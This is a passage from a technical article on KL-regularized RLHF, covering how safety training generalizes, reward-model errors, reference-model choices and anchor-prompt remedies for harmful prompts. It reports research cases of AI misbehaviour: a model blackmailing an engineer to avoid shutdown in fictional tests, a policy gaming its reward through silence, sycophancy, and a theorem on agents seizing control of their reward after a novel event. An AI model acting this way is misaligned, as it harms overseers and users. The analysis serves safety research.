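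## What training produces beyond the prompts it covered

The closed form gives the best distribution at every prompt, but developers train one network on a finite set of prompts, and users then send it others. To describe what the network does at any prompt, we can compare it with the reference directly. The realized tilt of a response is

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

where π is the policy that training actually produced. At the exact optimum, the realized tilt equals r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). Similarly, the realized shift is the number of nats by which the trained policy's log-odds of harm fall below L(x). It equals T(x) at the optimum, but elsewhere it can be smaller, larger or negative.

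### What the objective leaves open

The objective is an average over training prompts, so a policy's behavior on other prompts doesn't affect its score. Two policies that behave identically on every training prompt get the same score, even if one refuses all other harmful requests and the other complies with them. How the network generalizes determines which policy training produces.

Behavior on rare training prompts is nearly as unconstrained as on prompts that training didn't cover. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the gap identity for the whole training distribution, in which a policy falls short of the best score by β times the average of KL(π ‖ π*) over prompts. On the prompt where the reference does harm 99.9% of the time and the optimum, at T = 10 and β = 0.1, does harm 4% of the time, a policy that still behaves exactly like the reference loses 0.31 points.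 If one training prompt in 1,000 is like this, the average loss is 0.0003 points, too small to notice on a training curve.

### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

In DPO, the implicit reward is the realized tilt times β. It ranks a pair of responses correctly if training has moved the log-odds towards the better one, so its accuracy on new data shows how well the realized tilt generalizes. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how it would compare on new data with training on an explicit reward model, though their first results suggested similar performance.

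Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on one preference dataset and tested them on others, using three models with two to seven billion parameters. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out data from the training dataset and in over 90% of those on other datasets. The implicit reward was less accurate by three percentage points on average and by seven at most.

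In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the kind of change matters. They trained six models on the UltraFeedback chat data and measured how often each reward ranked a pair of responses correctly.

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
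| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model when the wording changed but better when the subject changed. A proposed explanation for the first result is that an explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. DPO instead adjusts the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the probability of one answer may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

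A small experiment shows how severe this can be. Models were trained to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, so training had moved the policy towards paraphrased disagreement. If safety training behaves similarly, a model that has learned one style of refusal may become less likely to refuse with different wording. This would matter most where the trained refusals don't fit, such as in a tool call or another language.

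A correct ranking doesn't guarantee good responses. Razin and colleagues trained a model to distinguish valid from invalid tours of a graph, where a valid tour visits every point once. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the policy never produced a valid tour. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even when the total probability of correct responses has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). Likewise, in a harmful context, the realized shift can have the right sign everywhere and still be smaller than L(x).

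An RLHF policy doesn't automatically gain the explicit reward's better accuracy, because the reward model isn't used when the policy answers users. Developers benefit only if they use the reward model to score responses to new prompts and train the policy on those too. Lin and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of DPO on new prompts. After two rounds, the model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the preferences between its responses came from an explicit reward, and 11.1% when they came from the implicit reward.

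### Safety training in unfamiliar situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, the model acts as an agent with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

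The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests, with responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehavior fell only to 15%, a shift of 0.5 nats in the log-odds. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to 3%, a shift of 2.2 nats. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But training on cases similar to the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

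The team then tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are quite unlike the tests, since the assistant has no goal of its own and takes no action. Misbehavior on the tests again fell to about 1%, and this model also did best in the audits. Two models can therefore have nearly the same realized shift on one set of prompts and different shifts on others. A developer who measures the shift only on prompts like the training data can't tell which model is safer in general.

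Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training is sparse, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. In that case the realized shift is near zero, and the log-odds of harm stay close to those of the pretrained model. Some of their results support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though safety training had become tied to one character. Adding tool definitions to the training chats substantially reduced misbehavior, even though the user's requests didn't require tools. Changing the prior also helped. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

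Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward or a KL penalty, so they don't test the closed form. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts reportedly produced similar effects. The results also cover only a few models and one family of tests, and nobody can yet predict from a training set how far its effect will extend.

### When the reward is wrong about harmful text

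On prompts that training does cover, the policy can still go wrong because the reward model does. If it overrates every harmful response by e points and scores safe ones correctly, the tilt multiplies the odds of harm by an extra factor of exp(e/β), so

T(x) = (true gap − e)/β.

An error larger than the true gap makes T negative, so the reward favors harm.

Errors that average zero can do the same. Suppose the errors on harmful responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, while all safe responses receive the same correct score. The average of exp(e/β) is then exp(s²/(2β²)), so

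T(x) = gap/β − s²/(2β²).

The first term grows as β shrinks, but the second grows faster. With a gap of one point and s = 0.5, T is 0.9 nats at β = 1, peaks at 2 nats at β = 0.25, falls to zero at β = 0.125 and is −2.5 nats at β = 0.1. In general, T never exceeds gap²/(2s²). For this reward, no β makes T large enough to outweigh an L(x) above 2 nats (an 88% probability of harm), even though the reward model ranks a random safe response above a random harmful one 97.7% of the time.

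This calculation holds only if there is a great variety of harmful responses. At β = 0.1, the responses that contribute most to the average have errors about five standard deviations above the mean, which occur in roughly one response in 3.5 million. If errors on safe responses were equally spread out, their effect would cancel the effect of errors on harmful ones. But reward models probably make larger errors on harmful text, since their training comparisons contain less of it.

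Ranking accuracy is thus a poor guide to T, and in practice it is also well below 97.7%. Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models ranked only about three-quarters of new pairs correctly, though those pairs compared general chat responses, not safe and harmful ones. Evidence from harmful contexts is less direct. Kutasov and colleagues selected training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than selecting them with a language model instructed to reject bad behavior, which had reduced misbehavior only to 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about good behavior in these dilemmas.

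Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the effect of such errors under the exact tilt. In their sycophancy task, a model answers a trivia question after the user has voiced belief in a wrong answer, and an automated judge rewards agreement with the user. They allowed only two answers, so they could compute the optimal policy directly. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. At β = 0.25 in the notation used here, the optimal policy chose it 37.7% of the time. A judge that overrated the wrong answer by about 0.7 points would produce this increase, which is 2.9 nats in log-odds.

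In the experiment on clinical notes, which used DPO, the judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. After the judge was corrected with eight labels on typical notes, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. The share fell to 1.0% when the eight labels came from the reweighted sample instead.

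In both experiments, the reference model rarely made the mistake, so the reward had to overcome a low prior. In a harmful context, L(x) is already positive, and an error in favor of harm increases it further.

### A reference that is only an imitation

A policy that stays close to the reference can also be far from the people the reference imitates, because the reference learned from limited data. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose that people never take some action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. A policy that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people.

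The imitator's training hardly penalizes this mistake, because learning to predict people means minimizing KL(people ‖ imitator), which is only 0.01 nats in this example. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the opposite order, KL(policy ‖ imitator). KL(policy ‖ people) can be large even when both of these divergences are small.

#### The theorem about novel situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns a prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

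Now suppose that something unprecedented happens. For every hypothesis about people's behavior, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until this event and afterwards predicts that people will pursue high reward by any means. Both fit the existing data equally well. Written as a program, the second hypothesis is Δ bits longer, because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for actions that achieve a chosen level of reward. The imitator therefore gives a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to hypotheses of the second kind.

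A policy that pursues high reward after the event then diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its remaining lifetime. If Δ is 30 and β is 0.1, the divergence is at most about 21 nats and the total penalty is at most 2.1 points. An agent that gains an extra 0.01 points per step by misbehaving offsets that penalty after about 210 steps.

The argument resembles the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues, with 2^(−Δ) in place of the ill-behaved component's weight α. In that model, a user's text makes the ill-behaved component more likely, whereas here the policy's own actions do. After those actions, continuing adds almost nothing to the KL penalty.

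More data about people barely helps. As the data accumulate, unprecedented events become harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

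#### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The policy earned between 0 and 1 points for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. The original Mixtral model also served as the reference. They capped the total divergence at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of using a penalty.

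With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the reference model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. An automated judge rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

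A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the policy's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the model that imitates them.

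In longer conversations with the same total KL allowance, the 20-nat teacher was silent a larger share of the time, even though the divergence per token was lower. A low average divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in long conversations.

The experiment confirms that a policy can steer its reference into simple behavior that people rarely show, with little KL divergence, but it does not confirm the theorem's most worrying claim, that an agent would wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence was a harmless strategy. The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy with a small divergence exists, not that training would find it.

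#### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives a routine action 90% and a risky one 10%, while another gives them 100% and 0%. The imitator takes the routine action 90% of the time, never takes the risky one, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

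If people's true behavior is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A policy's divergence from people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. The true hypothesis stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping hypotheses is low enough. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the imitator asks for help eventually falls towards zero.

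Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they would not rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The guarantee also covers only actions that the demonstrators avoid. Much of a language model's training text comes from people who wrote harmful things in harmful contexts, and an imitator with no uncertainty about this would not ask for help.

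### Training without the penalty

Some recipes for agents, like those for the reasoning models above, set β to zero. Lambert cites TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so TMax's developers removed the penalty.

Without the penalty, any policy that gives only top-scoring responses is optimal. As β approaches zero, the regularized optimum approaches one of these policies, the reference conditioned on getting the highest reward. If responses either succeed or fail, this is the reference conditioned on success, and it has the smallest divergence from the reference of any policy that always succeeds. This is because the divergence splits, as shown earlier, into a part between success and failure and a part within each class. The first part is the same for every policy that always succeeds, and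 the second is zero only for this one.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends towards this policy even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. The paper's theorem treats training as repeatedly reweighting the policy's samples by success and then fitting the policy to the result. Under some technical assumptions, including that the set of possible policies is convex, this process ends at the always-successful policy closest to the starting point.

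Their experiments support a weaker claim. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with rewards for success and no KL penalty. The model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same level on the new tasks lowered them considerably. How much a model forgot depended mostly on KL(original ‖ trained), measured on the new task. Of the four methods they compared on the science questions, the two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the original, whether or not they also learned from failures.

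A policy can lose the reference's preferences among equally good answers and still remain close to the reference. This could reconcile the claim above with the experiments of Li, Zheng and colleagues, which seem to conflict with it. In those experiments, reinforcement learning without a penalty lost these preferences and usually settled on one answer. For example, suppose the reference gives one successful answer 9%, another 1%, and failures 90%. Conditioning on success gives the two answers 90% and 10%, at a divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference. Always giving the first answer raises the divergence only to 2.41 nats.

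Ordinary gradient updates make this collapse more likely. They raise an answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so at first the common answer's score rises nine times as fast as the rare one's. The trained policy therefore tends to stay close to the starting model, but that doesn't make it a posterior.

#### Training time in place of β

Another part of the closed form still holds if each update exactly maximizes the reward minus β₀ times the divergence from the previous policy. The shifts then add up, as in the staged training of Kumar and colleagues, so after n updates the policy is the original reference tilted with a coefficient of β₀/n. With β₀ = 10, a hundred updates give the optimum for β = 0.1, and a thousand give the optimum for β = 0.01. The length of training therefore determines the reward shift, which grows with every update.

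Real updates only approximate this calculation, but it shows what changes in a harmful context. With enough training, a reward outweighs any L(x) on the prompts it covers, whether or not the reward is correct, because nothing keeps the policy close to the reference. An incorrect reward can therefore override even a strong preference for safe responses in the reference.

Training without a KL penalty still needs safe responses to reward, and where these are rare, most groups of samples contain none. Training with a penalty has the same difficulty, but the reward and the reference model define the target, regardless of which responses the training run happens to find. If a developer trains only on code or mathematics, no term in the objective preserves the refusals that earlier training produced. They persist only to the extent that the policy stays close to its starting point on prompts outside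 the training set.

#### A reward that needs no penalty

A cautious learned reward might make the KL penalty unnecessary, even where no program can check success. Xu, Kang and colleagues (*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025) repeatedly search for the responses that a reward model scores highest and train it to lower their scores relative to ordinary responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. This targets overestimates, the reward errors that the exponential magnifies most.

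On the Reddit summarization task, summaries picked with this reward as the best of several samples beat human summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original distribution, but its summaries were generally as good as or better than those from DPO and other leading methods, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues tested only summaries and film reviews, so it is unknown whether the method would remove a reward model's errors about harmful text.

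### Measuring the distance to the optimum

For a policy trained with a penalty, we can measure how far it is from the optimum at any one prompt. For each response, take r(x,y)/β and subtract the realized tilt. At the optimum, the result is log Z(x) for every response. For any other policy, the average over its own responses is

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*),

and the average over responses drawn from the optimum is

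log Z(x) + KL(π* ‖ π).

Subtracting the first average from the second cancels log Z(x) and leaves the sum of the two divergences. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the same principle, bounding log Z(x) from above and below to evaluate methods of sampling from a tilted language model.

Using both averages is important because KL(π ‖ π*) gives little weight to responses that the policy has stopped producing, so it can be small even after the policy collapses onto one good answer. KL(π* ‖ π) is large in that case because the optimum still produces the other answers.

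Suppose a trained policy does harm half the time on the 99.9% prompt, where the optimum does harm 4% of the time. If the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each class, the two averages are 0.90 nats below log Z(x) and 0.51 nats above it, so they are 1.4 nats apart. Drawing from the optimum takes the most computation. Rejection sampling needs about 960 draws from the reference per accepted response on this prompt, and about 18,000 on the prompt where the reference does harm 99.999% of the time.

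The clearest measurements so far come from problems small enough for researchers to compute the target exactly. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained small transformers that came close to the target when the penalty was large enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a modified reward reproduced their target distribution to numerical precision in settings with few possible outputs.

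Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They could calculate which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the original network's. Supervised training on that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Since forgetting closely followed divergence in this experiment, reinforcement learning had probably moved the network further than necessary.

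For large language models, there is only indirect evidence about whether training reaches the optimum. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger divergence from the reference than best-of-n sampling, whose divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. The closed-form policy earns the highest reward possible for its divergence, so a trained policy that diverges more than best-of-n without earning more reward cannot be at the optimum. Such comparisons usually average over ordinary prompts, and a policy can be close to the optimum on those but have barely moved from the reference on a rare harmful prompt.

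## Changing the reference or the penalty for harmful prompts

At a harmful prompt, the optimal policy usually does harm if L(x) exceeds T(x), so a remedy has to lower L, raise T, or replace the penalty that leads to this formula. The table covers the case where every safe response to a prompt scores g points more than every harmful one, so T is g/β.

| Change | Optimal policy's log-odds of harm |
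|---|---|
| None | L(x) − g/β |
| Show the reference a safer prompt x_s | L(x_s) − g/β |
| Use several references with weights wᵢ | Σ wᵢLᵢ(x) − g/β |
| Raise the reference to a power a | aL(x) − g/β |
| Set β separately for each prompt | L(x) − g/β(x) |
| Charge λ points for every harmful response | L(x) − (g + λ)/β |
| Keep only a fraction f of harmful pretraining text | about L(x) − ln(1/f) − g/β |

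The formulas for several references and for powers need further conditions, which come up below.

### Showing the reference a safer prompt

The penalty normally compares the policy and the reference after the same prompt, but the objective doesn't require this. Su and colleagues propose E-RLHF, which changes the anchor prompt, the prompt shown to the reference when the penalty is computed. For harmful prompts, the anchor is a safer version, x_s. The simplest way to write x_s is to put a sentence in front of x, such as "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:". The policy still sees only x. Its optimum becomes

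π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x_s) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) now sums over the reference's responses to x_s.

Changing the anchor is equivalent to keeping the ordinary penalty and adding a bonus to the reward. The new divergence, KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s)), differs from the ordinary one only in the logarithm of the reference probability, so the bonus is

β[log π_ref(y|x_s) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The bonus is positive for responses that the preface makes more likely. The tilt divides the bonus by β, which cancels the bonus's factor of β, so the bonus changes the log-odds of harm by L(x_s) − L(x). This change does not depend on β, and the reward's range does not limit it.

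Suppose the preface reduces the reference's rate of harm on some prompt from 99.9% to 60%. L then falls by 6.5 nats, from 6.9 to 0.4, which is more than twice the effect of a 3-nat reward shift. With that reward shift, the optimal policy does harm 7% of the time with the preface and 98% without it.

A preface has no effect if it doesn't change the reference's distribution over responses. A preface can also reduce T if it makes well-disguised responses a larger share of the harmful ones. A request for ethical conduct might do this by leading the reference to present harmful advice as responsible.

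In DPO, the change only affects how the reference's log-probabilities are computed, so it adds no compute to training. It also strengthens the early updates, because training starts from the reference's behavior without the preface, which already differs from its behavior with the preface. If the preface raises the log-probability of the safe response relative to the other response in a pair by 6.5 nats, the weight on that comparison at β = 0.1 starts at 0.66 instead of 0.5.

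### What the safety preface achieved

Su and colleagues tested the DPO version. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate how harmful each training prompt was from 1 to 10, and added the preface to prompts rated 6 or higher. They then tried 11 kinds of attack on the resulting models, including direct requests, suffixes found by automated search and jailbreaks written by people.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Helpfulness, MT-Bench |
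|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| DPO with safer anchors | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

On HarmBench, changing the anchor reduced attack success by 5 points, twice the reduction from DPO. In log-odds, though, the improvement over DPO is only about 0.2 nats on HarmBench and 0.4 on AdvBench, compared with 6.5 nats in the worked example. This conversion is rough because the models always chose the most likely next token, so attack success counts the prompts that worked rather than measuring the probability of harm on each one.

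The effect depended heavily on the wording of the preface. Four prefaces gave average attack success rates between 37.0% and 41.9% on HarmBench, compared with 42.0% for ordinary DPO. The weakest, a request for "a responsible and ethical answer", did slightly worse than DPO on AdvBench. The main results come from the best of the four, so they probably overstate the benefit a developer could expect from a preface chosen in advance.

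Putting the same prefaces on every training prompt, including harmless ones, made all four models less safe than putting them only on harmful prompts. On AdvBench, all four were also less safe than the model trained with ordinary DPO. A fifth preface, which asked for a safe and helpful response, did better when used on every prompt, reducing attack success on HarmBench to 40.7% and raising the helpfulness score to 6.9.

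The closed form can't explain why prefaces on harmless prompts should matter, because the optimum at a harmful prompt depends only on the anchor for that prompt. The loss of safety must therefore come from the way a single network generalizes across prompts. Perhaps a network trained with safer anchors only on harmful requests learns to treat those requests differently, while one trained with them on all prompts learns a general change of tone.

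The reason to use the method is that L(x_s) can be much lower than L(x). Su and colleagues justify it differently, by proving that the new optimum rules out every response that the reference could not produce after x_s. In practice the preface rules out nothing, because almost no text is strictly impossible for a language model.

Developers also have to recognize harmful prompts during training. If they miss one, its optimum stays at L(x) − T(x). If they label a harmless prompt as harmful, they pull the policy towards unnecessary caution. GPT-3.5 judged whether a prompt asked for something harmful, but it is more relevant whether the reference would respond harmfully. A friendly conversation about medicine may look harmless and still lead the reference to give dangerous advice. A developer could sample several responses to each training prompt from the reference and change the anchor wherever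 most of them are harmful. Developers don't need to recognize harmful prompts after deployment, but protection against new jailbreaks then depends on how well the training generalizes.

### Building an instruction into the model

Using a fixed preface resembles context distillation, an older technique that trains a model without an instruction to respond as it would with the instruction. Distillation minimizes KL(π_ref(·|x_s) ‖ π(·|x)), so its optimum is π_ref(·|x_s), with log-odds of harm L(x_s). Fine-tuning on the instruction's text would instead mainly teach the model to expect that text. Su and colleagues describe E-RLHF as a combination of context distillation and RLHF, and note that Meta distilled safety prefixes into Llama 2. In the worked example, the probability of harm would be 60% with distillation alone, 98% with the reward alone, and 7% with both.

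Inoculation prompting is meant for data that teach something useful together with something unwanted. It changes the policy's training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behavior, and omits that request after training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a theory in which what a model learns under one prompt carries over only partly to others.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time after a plain prompt and 50% of the time when asked to, and 95% of the training responses contain the bad behavior. If we train on plain prompts until the model matches the data, it misbehaves after them 95% of the time. If we add the request to the training prompts, the log-odds of misbehavior have to rise by only 2.9 nats to match the data. If half of this rise carries over to plain prompts, the model misbehaves after them 4% of the time. If the request had already produced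 bad behavior 90% of the time before training, that rate would be 1.4%.

This agrees with Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts work better when they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly before training. Such prompts can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit the behavior, perhaps because the model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play a villain. Weak carry-over may also keep the useful skill from reaching plain prompts.

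Inoculation is poorly suited to harmful contexts because it ties bad behavior to requests for it, and such requests are among the contexts that matter most here. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that suitable prompts could still elicit the inoculated traits fairly easily. In models trained on insecure code, even the instruction "You write secure code" could trigger misbehavior unrelated to code. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. The unwanted behavior then appears less in ordinary use, but users can still get it by asking explicitly. Tying the behavior to a password restricts access further.

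### Several references at once

A developer can penalize divergence from several references, with weights wᵢ that add up to one. Each divergence contains the logarithm of one reference's probability, and a weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The references therefore act like a single one, their weighted geometric mean:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · … · exp(r(x,y)/β).

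*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) presents this as the first exact solution. Earlier work solved an approximate objective, which combined the references by a weighted harmonic mean instead.

Between any two responses, the prior log-odds are now the weighted average of the references' log-odds. Suppose the same is true of the harmful and harmless classes. If one reference gives a harmful response to some prompt 99.9% of the time, a second does so 1% of the time, and the weights are equal, the combined L is 1.2 nats, which is a 76% probability of harm. A reward shift of 3 nats reduces this to 14%. If the second reference's probability of harm were only one in a million, the combined probability would be 3% even without the reward. A reference with extreme log-odds can outweigh one with log-odds closer to zero, either toward harm or away from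 it.

For whole classes, the average is exact only if the references give the responses within each class the same relative probabilities. With two equally weighted references, the full formula is

L(x) = [L₁(x) + L₂(x)]/2 + ln(O_harm/O_safe).

O measures the overlap between q₁ and q₂, the two references' distributions within a class. It is the sum of √(q₁(y)q₂(y)) over the responses y in that class, and ranges from 0 if the distributions share no responses to 1 if they are identical. If the references give the same harmful answers but refuse in very different words, O_harm might be 1 and O_safe 0.1. This adds 2.3 nats to L, so the probability of a harmful response in the example rises from 14% to 61%. A second reference is therefore safer if it refuses in much the same words as the first.

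### Turning the divergence around

The same paper covers a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite of the usual order. Its optimum is

π*(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / [M(x) − r(x,y)],

where M(x) is a number above the highest reward at x, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This is no longer a Bayesian update with exponentiated reward, and the log-odds of harm are no longer L(x) − T(x).

This change limits the policy's total probability of harm in harmful contexts. If safe responses score g points more than harmful ones, the denominator for every harmful response is larger than g, so that probability is below β/g, however rarely the reference gives a safe response. With a gap of one point and β = 0.1, the two penalties compare as follows.

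| Harm under the reference | Optimum, usual penalty | Optimum, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 4% | just under 10% |
| 99.999% | 82% | just under 10% |

The reversed penalty does worse on the first three prompts and far better on the last. It also removes most of the reference's protection against a faulty reward. Suppose the reward mistakenly scores harmful responses one point above safe ones on a prompt where one in a million of the reference's responses is harmful. The optimal policy then gives harmful responses 2% of the time under the usual penalty and more than 90% of the time under the reversed one. Reversing the penalty therefore makes sense only where the reward is more trustworthy than the reference.

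### Flattening the reference

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the reference to a power a before tilting it:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^a exp(r(x,y)/β).

When a is between 0 and 1, this flattens the reference, like sampling from it at a higher temperature. It is also a special case of the geometric mean above, where the other reference has weight 1 − a and gives every text the same probability. At a = 0, the original reference has no influence.

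Flattening multiplies the prior log-odds between any two responses by a, so it removes more nats when the context favors one response more strongly. If L shrank in the same proportion, setting a to 0.5 would reduce the optimal policy's harm rate on the 99.999% prompt from 82% to 1.4% at T = 10. The tipping point would move from L = T to L = T/a, as it would if β were multiplied by a. But flattening also weakens the reference's preference for safe responses where it has one. On a prompt where the reference does harm 1% of the time, the optimal policy's harm rate at T = 3 would rise from 0.05% to 0.5%.

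For whole classes, flattening also favors the one with more varied responses:

L_a(x) = aL(x) + (1 − a)(H_harm − H_safe).

H is the Rényi entropy of order a, which measures in nats how varied the responses within a class are. Refusals tend to be short and alike, while harmful answers can be long and differ in many details. If the entropy of the harmful answers is 20 nats higher than that of the refusals, setting a to 0.5 adds 10 nats towards harm, which more than cancels the 5.8 nats it removes on the 99.999% prompt.

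Flattening the reference can severely damage fluency. Suppose that at each step the reference divides 99% of its probability equally among ten sensible tokens and 1% among 50,000 nonsensical ones. Flattening each step with a = 0.9 raises the share of nonsense from 1% to 3.6%, and a = 0.5 raises it to 88%. The reward would have to correct this, but reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data.

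One experiment by Wang and colleagues avoids the problem by using a multiple-choice test and limiting the model's answer to one of five letters. They aim to reduce the exploitation of faulty rewards, and they use a small set of trusted scores to choose the weights on the reference and the reward. They allow the reward's weight to be negative, in case its opposite is a better guide. The experiments don't test flattening on free text in harmful contexts.

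In principle, a developer could flatten only the choice between safe and harmful responses. Adding

β(a − 1) log π_ref(class of y|x)

to the reward gives log-odds of exactly aL(x) − T(x) if rewards are constant within each class, and leaves the wording within each class alone. The difficulty is that this requires an estimate of the reference's total probability of a safe response, which may be one in 100,000.

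### A different β for each prompt

Lowering β only where the reference favors harm would avoid some of the damage from lowering it everywhere. To reduce harm at a prompt to a rate h, β must be

β(x) = g / {L(x) + ln[(1 − h)/h]}.

For a gap of one point and a target of 1%, this gives a β of 0.087 on the 99.9% prompt and 0.062 on the 99.999% prompt, both modest reductions from 0.1. But the developer has to know L(x), and the lower β still magnifies reward errors at these prompts.

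*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each preference pair. Three language models score how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are in the preference. The method multiplies the two scores and converts the product into a β between 0.03 and 0.3, so larger and clearer differences get a higher β.

He et al. describe a higher β as stronger enforcement. This is correct early in training, when a higher β makes the updates larger, but at the optimum a higher β makes the shift from the reference smaller. A one-point reward gap shifts the log-odds by 33 nats at β = 0.03 but by only 3.3 nats at β = 0.3. A serious and obvious safety violation, with its higher β, would therefore end up with a smaller shift than a doubtful difference in style with the same reward gap. Which effect dominates depends on how long training runs. The experiments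 measured general chatbot quality, not safety, and the method did better than a tuned single β on two of four models.

Pairs from the same prompt can also require incompatible shifts. The shift from response A to C must equal the shift from A to B plus the shift from B to C, and separate values of β for the three pairs generally break this rule. A single β per prompt preserves the closed form. In the method of Lee and colleagues, which adjusts β slightly for each pair, the optimum also keeps moving during training, because the average of the adjusted values becomes the starting β for the next step.

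### A separate price for harm

A single reward has to represent both helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them into a reward r(x,y) for helpfulness and a cost c(x,y) for harm. Training maximizes the usual penalized reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the optimum:

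π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp{[r(x,y) − λc(x,y)]/β} / Z(x).

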